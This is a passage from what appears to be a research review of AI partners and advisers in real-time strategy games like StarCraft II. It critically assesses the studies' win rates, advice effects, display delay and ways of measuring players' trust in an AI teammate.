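| 4 novices | 0% | 42% | 4.7 |
| 4 intermediate players | 58% | 75% | 4.2 |
| 4 experts | 100% | 100% | 3.1 |

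Each win rate represents only 12 matches, so the novices went from no wins to five. If the matches were independent, chance alone would rarely produce such a difference ($p \approx 0.04$). But the novices' matches came from just four people, two of whom could have won all five. The intermediate players won nine matches instead of seven, which could easily be luck. The experts won every match without help, so their win rate could not improve.

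Experts may also have rated the system lower because it followed their orders less well. The researchers scored this at 2.8 out of 5 for experts, compared with 4.1 for novices and 4.4 for intermediate players. Experts may give more complicated orders, or have less need for a strategy adviser.

The study also didn't test the system playing alone, so the results don't show that the human and the AI worked well as a team. If the behaviour tree would win 60% of matches without human input, the novices' 42% would mean that they had lowered its win rate. If it would win none, the novices and the system would have achieved something together that neither could do alone.

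The abstract of *Adaptive Command* also reports particular benefits for players with disabilities, but the study describes no participants with disabilities and gives no results for them. Delegated control could plausibly help people who find rapid input difficult. *Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments* (2026) examines this idea outside RTS games, in a study where 13 participants shared control with a human copilot or a software agent. A software agent could be useful even if players prefer a human copilot, because a human has to be available and in the same place.

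### Advice without control

*RTSMate* describes an older companion that gives tactical and strategic tips during an RTS game. Most players who tested it found it useful and performed better with it.

Tanksley, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *A Robot Advisor to Improve Computerized Game Play*, tested whether advice has a lasting effect. Thirty-three people played three rounds of a StarCraft II minigame where the goal was to produce as many marines (basic soldiers) as possible in just over four minutes. In the second round, a third got no advice, a third saw the action that a trained agent most recommended, and a third saw how strongly the agent recommended each of five actions.

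| Average number of marines | Round 1, no advice | Round 2, advice for two groups | Round 3, no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 14.6 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| One recommendation | 12.5 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| Five recommendations | 15.4 | 16.7 | 19.2 |

The groups did almost equally well while the advisers were on, and finished within one marine of each other. The group with one recommendation improved most, but it also started lowest, so some of its extra improvement may have been recovery from a poor first round.

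The researchers report a larger benefit after leaving out people who barely improved. Among the rest, those who had seen one recommendation gained 12.5 marines, compared with 7.1 for those without an adviser. This comparison is misleading because it selects people by the result the advice was supposed to affect. If an adviser helped some people and confused others, leaving out the confused ones would make the adviser look better than it was.

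Delay may have limited the advice's effect. The system updated the display five times a second and, to prevent flickering, combined 99% of the old value with 1% of the new one each time. After $n$ updates, $0.99^n$ of the old advice remains, so halving it takes 69 updates, or about 14 seconds. A player who waited for the display to change could therefore be late with every new building.

Participants rated the five recommendations as more helpful than the single one (6.4 versus 4.3 out of 10), although the groups performed about equally.

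### Trust in an RTS partner

No study appears to have measured trust in an AI teammate in an RTS, though Chua and colleagues measured trust in an opponent in StarCraft II. Only *Adaptive Command* counted wins with an RTS partner, and only the study of the two-unit survival scenario collected enjoyment ratings. The nearest evidence on how people feel about giving a partner spoken orders comes from a shooter studied by Wei and colleagues, whose players overwhelmingly favoured the speaking agent for casual play.

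Playing against an agent doesn't necessarily teach people how good it is. Penney and colleagues describe research by Kim and colleagues in which experienced StarCraft players played against several bots and rated the bots' skill. The players' ranking differed from the ranking based on the bots' win rates in AI competitions.

Delegated control is an unusually direct way to measure reliance, because the game can record every time the player takes units back. Leaving the hydralisks to the AI during a fight that could decide the match is better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire answer. But a player too busy to intervene would look just as trusting. Researchers could tell these cases apart by pausing some matches at random and offering the player the units back. A player who has time to think and still leaves them with the AI is probably doing so by choice.
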